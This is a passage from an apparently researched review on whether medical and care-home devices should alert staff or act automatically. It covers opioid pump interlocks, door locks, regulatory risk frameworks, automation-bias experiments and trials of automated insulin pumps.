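A fallback mode usually also needs a person to take over. The FDA recommends that the device tell the user why it stopped automatic control, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem. It also recommends that designers allow for how long users take to respond. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise the controller might repeat a dose that a nurse had just given by hand. A closed-loop device therefore still relies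 on advisory alerts in situations it can't handle, and its safety case has to include the chance that nobody responds to them.

### The opioid pump interlock

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief with a pump that gives a small dose of an opioid, such as morphine, when they press a button. Further presses then have no effect for a set time. Opioids can slow breathing enough to kill, but a patient who gets too drowsy normally stops pressing. This protection fails if a relative presses the button, if a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration, or if the pump also gives a continuous background dose.

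As a further safeguard, an interlock can stop an opioid pump and alert a nurse when a pulse oximeter on the patient's finger estimates that blood oxygen has fallen below a limit. The interlock can't give any drug. Wrongly continuing the opioid can be fatal, whereas wrongly stopping it leaves the patient in pain until someone restarts the pump. This difference justifies letting the interlock stop the pump without approval, even if many stops are unnecessary.

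False stops still matter, and they can happen when a finger clip slips off or misreads because the patient moves. Suppose a hospital uses the interlock for 1,000 patient-nights, false low readings occur 2,000 times, and a nurse takes 40 minutes on average to restart the pump. If the interlock acts on every low reading, patients lose about 1,330 hours of pain relief, or 80 minutes per patient per night. If it acts only after 30 seconds of low readings, and this removes 90% of the false stops, the loss falls to eight minutes per patient per night. The 30-second delay matters little if breathing takes many minutes to slow dangerously. Untreated pain may also make a patient breathe shallowly and avoid coughing, so a design that ignores pain can cause other medical problems.

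The machine can stop the drug by itself, but it is better for a nurse to examine the patient before restarting it. An automatic restart when the reading recovers would shorten false stops further. But the reading may recover because a nurse has given the patient extra oxygen or shaken them awake, while the opioid is still in the body. The pump could then give another dose to a patient who is about to fall asleep again.

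The interlock also misses some real emergencies. A patient on extra oxygen can have a normal oximeter reading for some time while breathing dangerously slowly, because the oximeter measures oxygen, not breathing. A sensor for carbon dioxide in the breath can detect the problem earlier, but it can give false readings when the tube under the nose moves. Stopping the pump prevents the next dose but doesn't remove the opioid the patient has already received, so the interlock may not save the patient if the nurse ignores the alert.

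### Veto windows and automatic door locks

A care robot could give a resident time to stop an automatic call for help, much as the Apple Watch does. After detecting a possible fall, the robot might ask the resident whether they are all right and call for help if they don't answer within ten seconds. A resident who doesn't answer may be unconscious, but may also be asleep or hard of hearing.

How long the veto window should be depends on how fast people can respond and how much harm the delay does. Suppose the robot detects 100 possible falls, of which ten are real, and half of the unhurt residents answer within ten seconds. With a ten-second window, the robot makes 45 unnecessary calls. If 80% answer within a minute, a one-minute window cuts that number to 18. Someone lying on the floor with a broken hip will usually come to little extra harm from another 50 seconds, so the longer window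 is better. A cardiac arrest leaves far less time, so a defibrillator with a cancel button needs a short window. If people need longer to respond than the patient can safely wait, a veto window is no use, and the designer has to improve the detector or make the action less harmful, for example by having the robot call a carer in the building before it calls an ambulance.

Agler warns that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. Unlike a dose limit, a countdown during which staff can cancel the action protects the patient only if someone is at the nursing station, notices the warning and knows that the action is wrong.

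An automatic door lock is harder to make safe, because a door can't be partly locked and a resident with dementia may not understand how to cancel the lock. But designers can limit how long the door stays locked. The Life Safety Code, a fire standard that federal rules apply to US nursing homes, permits delayed-exit locks under certain conditions. Once someone pushes on the door for a moment, the lock must release within 15 seconds, or 30 if the authorities approve. It must also release when the sprinklers or fire detectors activate or the power fails.

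This arrangement gives a carer a few seconds to reach a resident who is trying to leave. If no carer comes, the resident gets out and may be in danger from traffic or cold, but the door won't trap them in a fire. The code also allows locks without a timed release where residents' clinical needs justify them and staff can readily open the doors. These locks protect better against wandering, but a resident who wants to leave depends entirely on staff to open the door. If a bed sensor operates such a lock, a wrong reading can confine someone who is going to breakfast.

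### When an alert acts as a restraint

Alerts can restrict people too. A position-change alarm goes off when a resident starts to get up from a bed or chair. It may use a pressure pad, a clip on the resident's clothing or an infrared beam. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency that sets conditions for US nursing homes receiving public insurance money. In its guidance for inspectors, CMS warns that an alarm the resident can hear may discourage movement. A resident may sit still to avoid the noise, the embarrassment or the annoyance to others. CMS says the alarm may then have the effect of a physical restraint on that resident.

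When an alarm counts as a restraint, federal rules forbid nursing homes from using it for discipline or for the convenience of staff. If a resident's medical symptoms call for a restraint, the home must use the least restrictive alternative for the least amount of time and keep reassessing the need for it. A home that puts alarms on every resident who has ever fallen would struggle to show that it meets these requirements. CMS does not count door and lift alarms against wandering as position-change alarms. An alert that only a carer's pager receives is much less likely to frighten a resident, but it can still restrict them if the carer responds to every page by telling them to sit down.

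The earlier comparison of the two designs counted the use of staff attention as the only drawback of an alert. With attentive staff and a harm of 1 for a wrong action, an advisory alert was worth about 1.4 and an automatic response about 1.0. If each audible alarm also does 0.5 of harm to the resident, the advisory alert is worth only about 0.9, and a silent automatic response becomes slightly better. The 0.5 is an assumption, and residents' own accounts of alarms are better evidence of the size of this harm. Still, an alert isn't always less harmful to the resident than an automatic response, and changing who hears the alert can matter as much as deciding who acts.

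### How regulators grade independence and harm

The FDA's newest risk framework also takes into account that information can do serious harm. The agency set it out on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices that use AI to generate text, images or other content. The framework's first axis is how independently a function acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes this axis as running from non-directive information, through directing an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

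The examples show why the FDA uses both axes, activity and consequences. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, a score that predicts a future cardiovascular event is in the lowest category of activity, and a device that prescribes antibiotics for a throat infection by itself is in the highest. But that device may carry a different risk from one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because the treatment can cause fatal bleeding. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, notes that software that only gives advice can still rank high for consequences, as when it advises on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to change an insulin dose. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive.

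The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, since patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports two further questions that apply to monitoring. One concerns conversations that may start with general information and gradually become more directive. The other concerns tools that decide when to call for help, which can do harm by calling too often as well as too rarely. For a care-home resident, calling too often could mean repeated, frightening trips to hospital.

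Lenz compares the two axes to an international standard for risk management, in which risk combines the probability and the severity of harm. On this reading, more independence means less oversight, and so a higher probability that a wrong output harms someone. This supports the claim that automatic action is riskier, but only if the overseer catches errors. A fatigued nurse who approves everything doesn't lower the probability of harm, even though requiring approval would give the device a better position on the first axis. The framework also doesn't show how well staff do without the device. The FDA accounts for this in its closed-loop advice by counting fewer dosing errors and faster treatment as benefits.

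The discussion paper is not guidance and doesn't change FDA policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not specified how much scrutiny devices in each part of the grid would face, or how the grid relates to its three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but recommends refinements. It was one of more than 500 comments the FDA received, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

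The FDA is considering a test called "shadow deployment", in which a device runs during normal care but its outputs don't affect patients. Arnold & Porter list it among several ways to confirm performance in the clinic. It would help with the choice between alerting and acting, because a care home could count how often a system would have locked a door or called an ambulance by mistake. It works less well for closed loops. The patient gets a different dose from the one a pump in shadow mode calculates, so the next reading doesn't show what the pump's dose would have done.

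The FDA also held a workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026, announced as *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), to discuss the benefits and risks of robots with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Agler notes that a device in the moderate-risk class may need the FDA's most demanding form of approval once it acts autonomously.

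The European Union puts more weight on what the overseer can do. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the conditions for useful oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out.

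Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It can be enough to have a person "on the loop", who can monitor the system and stop it, so an insulin pump could adjust doses all night under that kind of oversight. The 2024 text set August 2027 as the start date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and August 2026 for most other high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date for products to as late as August 2028, and the date for the other uses to as late as December 2027.

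The Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if it uses AI and an outside body must assess its safety. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A system that locks a door whenever a bed sensor registers no weight would probably fall outside the Act, even though a mistake could trap a resident.

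## Laboratory and simulator experiments on people working with automation

Hazard analysis can identify ways a nurse might miss a machine's error, but measuring how often this happens requires observation. Human-factors researchers study this by having people run a simulated system, such as a spacecraft cabin or a power station, with software that does varying amounts of the work, and making the software fail at some point. People whose software did more of the work have tended to cope worse after it failed, which supports part of the case against automatic action. But people who kept the final decision also approved a great deal of wrong advice.

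### A trade-off across 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Several of these researchers had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later function in a sequence of four, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or did more of the work within one function.

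The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well the participants did. Conditions that didn't differ significantly shared a rank. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. For each pair of conditions, one is added to a total if participants did better in the more automated condition, and subtracted if they did worse. Dividing the total by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties, gives a value between −1 and 1.

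Suppose one group works without an aid and three others have aids of increasing automation. The group without an aid does worst, the group with the most automated aid does best, and the two in the middle tie. In five of the six pairs of groups, the one with more automation does better, and the remaining pair ties. Tau is therefore 5/√(6 × 5), or .913, where 6 is the number of pairs that differ in automation and 5 is the number that differ in performance. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found this order for routine performance in one of the 18 experiments.

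The meta-analysis then averaged tau across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | Better in 12, no different in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after taking back manual control | 9 | −.337 | Worse in 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | Worse in 5, no different in 4, better in 2 |
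| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −.242 | Lower in 6, no different in 4, higher in 2 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. The averages for performance and situation awareness were statistically significant, and the average for workload narrowly missed significance. Tau measures how consistently the results point in one direction, not how much harm a failure does, so a value of −.337 could come from one-second delays or from crashes.

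The most important result for monitoring comes from six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that also select an action. With the systems that select an action, routine performance tended to be better (average tau .68), but performance after a failure tended to be worse (average tau −.90). The explanation offered in the meta-analysis is that people who choose actions themselves keep up with the situation, and so are better prepared to take over.

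If this is right, the usual line between advising and acting is in the wrong place. A low-glucose alarm only analyses information, but software that proposes an insulin dose selects an action, even if a nurse has to approve it. A hospital that chose recommendations over automatic dosing would then still face much of the risk it was trying to avoid.

The −.90 is weakly supported, however, because only two of the six experiments seem to have supplied a figure for manual control after a failure (−.816 and −1), and both came from the same research group. The −.816 comes from Manzey and colleagues, who found no difference between an aid that only diagnosed a fault and one that also recommended what to do. Participants did worse only if their aid also carried out the actions. An earlier experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999),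 had a similar result. People recovered less well from a failure when they no longer carried out the task themselves, whereas automating the decisions was associated with higher situation awareness. The experiments agree fairly well that automation makes people perform worse when they have to take over after a failure, but not on whether this effect begins when the software recommends an action or when it performs one.

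### The spacecraft, the icy wing and the command post

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and other values in range by itself. When a valve stuck or a sensor failed, participants had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, they had to record carbon dioxide levels and respond to an icon on the screen.

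One group worked without help. A second group had software that diagnosed each fault, a third had software that also listed the necessary actions, and a fourth had software that carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. Everyone worked five 40-minute blocks, with the software available only in the middle three. Its first 18 diagnoses were right and the nineteenth was wrong. The researchers had told participants that the software was not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis.

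While the software worked, all three groups that had it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the group without it. The group with the most automated version took 21 seconds on average to order the right repair, while the other two aided groups took about 28, even though all three got the same diagnosis. The most automated group was faster partly because it spent less time checking, and on the most complicated faults it skipped more of the necessary checks.

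When the software gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 participants using it followed that diagnosis. Of the 14 who faced the same fault without software, 13 diagnosed it correctly. The degree of automation made no significant difference. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis included six of the 14 participants who got only a diagnosis, seven of the 14 who also got recommendations, and five of the 14 whose software did the rest of the work. A moderate difference could easily go unnoticed in groups this small, but there is no sign that the less automated aids made people better at catching errors.

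Of the 18 people misled by the software's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the software was right, while those who caught the error spent longer. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many looked at the contradictory numbers without taking them in. A hospital log showing that a nurse opened the glucose chart before approving a dose is therefore poor evidence that the nurse properly checked it.

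In the last block, without the software, participants who had carried out the actions themselves controlled the system better than they had at the start. Those with the most automated version did slightly worse, though their ability to diagnose faults had not declined. A similar loss of practice could matter when an insulin pump enters its fallback mode and a nurse who hasn't adjusted insulin by hand for months has to take over.

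Experienced professionals can also follow wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which airline pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid than without one when the information was accurate, but did worse than without an aid when it was wrong. They often followed the wrong information even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information harmed their performance more when the aid also recommended a response.

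Rovira and colleagues (2007) used simulated military command decisions to compare an aid that organised information with three that gave increasing help with the decision itself. Accurate advice of every kind improved performance. Inaccurate advice made decisions less accurate than they were without an aid, most of all when the software recommended a single option.

These two experiments support a distinction between informing and recommending, but the experiment by Manzey and colleagues does not. One possible reason is that their least automated aid already gave a definite diagnosis, which almost determined the repair. A bed sensor that reports "resident out of bed" leaves a carer more to work out than one that reports "resident has fallen", even if neither recommends anything.

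The way a person gives consent may also affect how carefully they check. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the spacecraft task with software that acted unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants with this veto window spent more time checking than those who had to carry out the recommendations themselves. One reason may be that they gained nothing by hurrying, since the software waited the full time, whereas participants who could trigger the repair with a quick confirmation had a reason to hurry. The groups also faced different time pressure and improved with practice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how participants gave consent. Still, requiring approval does not automatically make people more careful, particularly when a busy nurse can silence a prompt by pressing "yes".

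Leaving the final action to people can also help them stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots. On a monitoring task, pilots who controlled weapon release responded faster than those under full automation.

### Do trained crews show the same trade-off?

Most of these findings come from students who had learned an unfamiliar task in a few hours. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone else. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed after taking back manual control,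 and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning argued from this evidence that designers of complex workplaces should not rely on the predicted trade-off.

But one of the four is the icing experiment, which contributes only its results for routine performance to this comparison. The meta-analysis has no figure for how the pilots did when the advice was wrong, which is where they showed the kind of loss the theory predicts. The evidence on experts is thin, but there is slightly more of it than the four rows of numbers suggest.

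Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported a test of eight licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures either by hand or with a computer system that did increasing amounts of the work. During each scenario, a pressure-relief valve stuck open. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or change their workload. It improved their situation awareness, which is the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict.

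Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection was that the valve had failed but the automation was still working correctly, so it could well have helped the crews deal with the valve. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators rated how important various plant readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and during failures. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, which Wickens and colleagues thought deserved more weight.

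Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). A larger analysis, with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, again found no effect on response time or performance. This largely answers the complaint about sample size, but not the others.

The argument resumed in 2024, in a set of commentaries on what should count as an automation failure. One critic accepted that a stuck valve was a realistic failure but kept her other objections. She also cited 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58% of them, the crew had lost track of the situation. The nuclear researchers replied that the stuck valve had affected the plant repeatedly during each scenario, so a questionnaire at the end was a fair measure of whether crews had followed events. They still saw no reliable pattern in realistic workplaces. Another contributor recommended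 statistics that can measure the support for "no effect", because an ordinary significance test can only fail to find an effect.

The accident figures show that experts lose track of automated systems, but not that more automation makes this more likely, because they leave out the flights on which the crew noticed the problem. The trade-off originally claimed appears fairly often among novices on laboratory tasks, but the critics are right that nobody has shown it reliably among trained crews doing their own jobs. One study of such crews found nothing like it.

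In a hospital, the stuck valve resembles a patient who starts to bleed while every device at the bedside works normally. Automation that handles routine steps may leave a nurse freer to deal with such an emergency. The nuclear study provides no evidence about cases where the automation itself is wrong, such as a glucose sensor that reads too high. A night carer also may not resemble a reactor crew, whose members had licences, written procedures and colleagues in the same room. A carer who works alone and learned to use a new pager last week may have more in common with the engineering students.

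### Clinicians who get wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias test more directly whether clinicians catch a system's errors, by giving them advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

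| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect suggestions may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, not from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were with no support.

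*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the experiment closest to patient monitoring. The researchers tested three AI aids for recognising patients who were about to have an emergency, including combinations of recommendations and explanations. According to *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary by the nurse leaders' association AONL, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely remotely monitored patients were to need urgent care. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but inaccurate predictions sharply reduced it. The researchers conclude that hospitals should test the software and its users together, and say in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that "the joint human-machine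 capabilities" are what matter.

These results weaken the argument for advisory alerts, which assumes that a person will stop wrong actions. The hypothetical hospital in the earlier safety case needed its nurses to stop 95% of dangerous insulin proposals, and none of the groups of radiologists or students came close to that. But a person who stops some errors is still better than nobody, at least for preventing wrong actions. In the spacecraft experiment, 24 of the 42 participants with software rejected the wrong diagnosis, whereas a fully automatic system would have acted on it every time.

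*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that adding an explanation to the advice doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to the software when its output is harder to check, as the spacecraft participants did on complicated faults. This suggests making the output easier to check. A nurse who can test a proposal with one finger-prick in 30 seconds is more likely to check it properly than one who has to search three charts.

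Another option is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the advice. The spacecraft results give this some support, since 93% of the participants without software diagnosed the critical fault correctly, compared with 57% of those with it. A screen that hides the proposed dose until the nurse has entered a test result, as in the safety case, would apply the same principle, but would lose some of the time the software was meant to save.

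### Answering alarms as often as they prove true

Unreliable alarms often cause harm because people trust them too little, unlike wrong advice, which causes harm when people trust it too much. In a pattern called probability matching, people spread their choices in proportion to how often each one is rewarded. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one of which brings a reward on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. The best strategy is to press the better button every time, which wins on 70% of trials. Someone who matches presses it on only 70% of trials and wins on 58%, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

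With alarms, matching means answering them about as often as they have proved true. In the hypothetical care home with 50 residents, 95 of the year's 533 fall alerts were true, or 18%. Carers who answered 18% of alerts, without knowing which were real, would go to about 17 of those 95 residents and leave 78 on the floor until someone found them by chance. Even if the carers judged perfectly whenever they went, the harm at which automatic action and an alert are equally good would rise from about 0.5 to 1.9, on the scale where a prompt correct action is worth 10. That is slightly worse than the result for fatigued staff.

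Matching is a poor rule for alarms because a missed fall is far worse than a wasted trip, whereas every wrong choice in the two-button task is equally bad. Even if only 18% of alarms are true, the right response may be to answer all of them. The danger is that carers' habits adjust to how often the alarm is right and take too little account of how serious a true alarm can be.

It is uncertain how far people behave this way. As its title indicates, the paper on probability matching disputes that matching is people's default strategy. Carers also have information that a person choosing between two buttons lacks. They may know, for example, that one resident always sets off the sensor at midnight and that another has just started taking a sleeping pill. If they use this to choose which alerts to answer, they will miss fewer falls than someone who answers at random.

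Driving experiments suggest that false alarms can cancel the benefit of a warning even for people who are paying attention. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 study, an early warning sound helped people find a road hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though only 80% of the warnings were reliable and the rest came at the wrong time. In a second experiment, also with 80% reliability, the errors included false alarms and the warnings brought no benefit. How common hazards were also differed between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference in results. The sounds did not indicate where the hazard was, so a pager that gives the resident's room number could work better.

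Making a fall detector more accurate could lead carers to start answering its alerts again, but it could also make them less likely to doubt a report that nothing is wrong.

### Short tasks and few patients

The spacecraft participants used their software for two hours before it misled them, whereas a nurse may use a pump for years. Over that time the nurse could become more complacent, but could also learn when the pump tends to go wrong, such as when a patient is lying on the sensor. Participants in most experiments cannot learn such patterns because the failures occur at random.

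Experiments also make failures unusually common. Three in ten of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept. People often miss an automated system's first failure and do better on later ones, so sessions with several failures can make human supervision look more reliable than it would be on a ward. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more strongly than a period of reliable operation did. Hospitals could apply this finding by including a few deliberate errors in training.

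Many experiments also use the wrong type of failure for studying monitoring. They switch the automation off or have it make an unexplained mistake, but a monitoring system is more likely to fail because sound software gets a bad reading. Of the 164 studies of automated driving examined in one of the 2024 commentaries, only two used failures of this broader kind, in which working parts combine to produce a wrong result.

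Few of the participants in these experiments were looking after patients or residents. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used nurses or carers, and all but 12 of the participants in the remote-monitoring study were nursing students. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised studies of AI advice for doctors use written cases or structured tasks instead of a consultation that unfolds as the doctor talks to a patient. With a written case, a clinician cannot see a patient turn pale or hear them complain of feeling shaky, so these studies may leave out the information that would make a clinician doubt the software.

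Most of the experiments also kept a person involved throughout. Even the most automated spacecraft software waited for a participant to confirm its diagnosis. Comparing such aids shows how automation changes the person's behaviour, but to find out whether a pump that adjusts insulin by itself harms fewer patients than a nurse who responds to an alarm, researchers have to assign some patients to each.

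## Clinical trials of devices that act on sensor readings

Trials of insulin pumps come closest to a direct test of the claim that automatic action is riskier. In the best of them, the same people wore a glucose sensor for two long periods, once with a pump that acted on the readings and once with a pump that left the decisions to them. They did better with the automatic pump. Automatic control of oxygen and anaesthesia also does better than manual control on most measures, but researchers have not shown that it improves survival. Defibrillators save lives by acting automatically, though a large trial of their settings suggests they can do serious harm if they act too soon.

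### How an automated pump chooses a dose

Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues explain in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (2026) that current insulin pumps change their background rate or give very small extra doses, commonly every five minutes. The dose depends on the latest sensor reading, how fast glucose is changing, and the glucose level the software predicts, usually for 30 to 60 minutes later.

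Most of these pumps use model predictive control, which Khodaei and colleagues describe as an optimisation problem. The software starts from the latest reading and uses a model of the patient to predict what different sequences of doses would do. It chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost

q(x₀, u₀) + q(x₁, u₁) + … + q(xₙ, uₙ),

where u is the dose at each step, x is the patient's predicted state, including glucose, and q is a penalty that might grow as glucose moves away from the target. Limits on x and u exclude any sequence that would take glucose too low or exceed a maximum dose. The pump gives only the first dose in the sequence. At the next step it takes a new reading and plans again from the beginning.

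Because the pump recalculates the dose every five minutes, one bad reading usually does little damage. For example, a patient might get 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, or about 0.07 units per dose, and have glucose that falls by 30 mg/dl for each extra unit. If a falsely high reading makes the pump triple a single dose, the extra 0.13 units lower this patient's glucose by about 4 mg/dl. A sensor that reads high for hours is far more dangerous, and so is a false reading that triggers one of the larger correction doses some pumps give.

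### Automatic pumps compared with sensors and alarms

Three randomised trials in older adults with type 1 diabetes compared pumps that adjust insulin automatically with sensor-augmented pumps. A sensor-augmented pump shows the wearer the sensor's readings and sounds alarms, but it delivers insulin at a preset rate until the wearer changes it. This is close to an advisory system in which the patient decides whether to act. Each participant used each kind of pump for three to four months, in random order, so differences between people had little effect on the comparison.

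| Trial | Participants | Time in range, automatic and advisory | Time with low glucose | Severe low-glucose events, automatic and advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACL (2022) | 30, aged 60 or over | 75.2% and 69.0% | 0.5 points less with the automatic pump | 3 and 2 events |
| CamAPS FX trial (2022) | 37, aged 60 or over | 79.9% and 71.4% | No increase | 0 and 2 events |
| AIDE-T1D (2025) | 82, aged 65 to 86 | 74% and 66% | 1.58% and 2.57% | 1–2% and 4% of participants |

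Time in range is the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/l), and low glucose is anything below that range. Most of the figures come from Galeano and colleagues. Those for severe events come from the trial summary in the Health Research Authority's *24/7 closed-loop in older subjects with type 1 diabetes* for CamAPS FX, and from Washington State University's *New Tech for Managing Type 1 Diabetes is Effective for Older Adults* for AIDE-T1D, which the university helped to run. In AIDE-T1D, the automatic pump gave people about two more hours a day in range and cut the time with low glucose from 37 minutes a day to 23.

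AIDE-T1D also tested a third pump, which paused insulin when it predicted low glucose but never added any. It cut time with low glucose to 1.67%, nearly as far as the fully automatic pump did, but time in range was 67%, hardly better than with alarms alone. The fully automatic pump, which could also add insulin, reached 74% without causing more low glucose. The trial therefore supports automating pauses, but not the earlier suggestion that extra doses need a nurse's approval. For these patients, requiring approval of every extra dose would probably have given up most of the improvement in time in range without making them safer. Hospital patients whose insulin needs change from day to day may be different.

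In ORACL the benefits were greatest overnight. This would make sense if the weak point of an advisory pump is the person who has to respond, since a sleeping person may not hear the alarm or may be too drowsy to deal with it. But automatic pumps have alarms too. AJMC's *Closed loop insulin delivery has glycemic benefits during sleep* reports that sleep quality in ORACL got worse with the automatic pump even as overnight glucose improved, and the researchers hoped that better systems would disturb sleepers less. In interviews reported by Galeano and colleagues, some ORACL participants described better sleep and relief from constant vigilance, so the effect on sleep may have varied from person to person.

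Severe low-glucose events, in which the person needs someone else's help, matter more to patients than a few percentage points of time in range. They were rare in all three trials, and in ORACL there was one more with the automatic pump than without it. Galeano and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five trials, with 482 older adults, in which automatic pumps reduced the odds of severe low glucose by 84%. That is a very large effect to base on so few events, so it is safer to conclude that automatic pumps did not make severe events more common and may well have prevented some. The evidence that automatic pumps reduce ordinary low glucose is stronger, particularly for people who get it often. In a trial of 72 adults at high risk, the pumps cut time below range by 3.7 percentage points, or 53 minutes a day.

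Too little insulin is also dangerous because it can cause ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. Two participants in AIDE-T1D developed ketoacidosis while using the fully automatic pump. User errors and system interruptions contributed. One ORACL participant developed it while using the sensor-augmented pump. Any insulin pump carries this risk, because the wearer normally has no long-acting insulin in reserve if the flow stops.

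The trials provide much less evidence about the people most likely to live in a care home. According to the medical news service medwireNews, ORACL's participants were free of frailty. AIDE-T1D excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, although those with mild impairment managed the devices as well as the others did. According to Washington State University, training took more time and effort than it would with younger people. American guidelines recommend that frail patients spend less than 1% of their time with low glucose, and AIDE-T1D participants did not meet this target even with the automatic pump. But the trial had deliberately recruited people who were already spending at least 1.5% of their time with low glucose.

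Data from ordinary use look even better. Among 8,542 people aged 65 or over who used one pump, glucose was in range more than 78% of the time on average and low less than 1% of the time. There was no comparison group, and the data come from people who chose the pump, could get it and kept using it.

### Trials in type 2 diabetes

Results in type 2 diabetes depend heavily on what the comparison group received. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) assigned two thirds of its participants to an automatic pump for 13 weeks and left the rest on their existing insulin treatment. All 319 participants had continuous glucose sensors, according to Liu's summary for clinicians. The automatic group gained 14 percentage points more time in range than the others. One person in the automatic group had a severe low-glucose event, and nobody in the other group did. Since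 both groups had the sensor, its readings alone can't explain the gain, though some of it may come from replacing injections with a pump.

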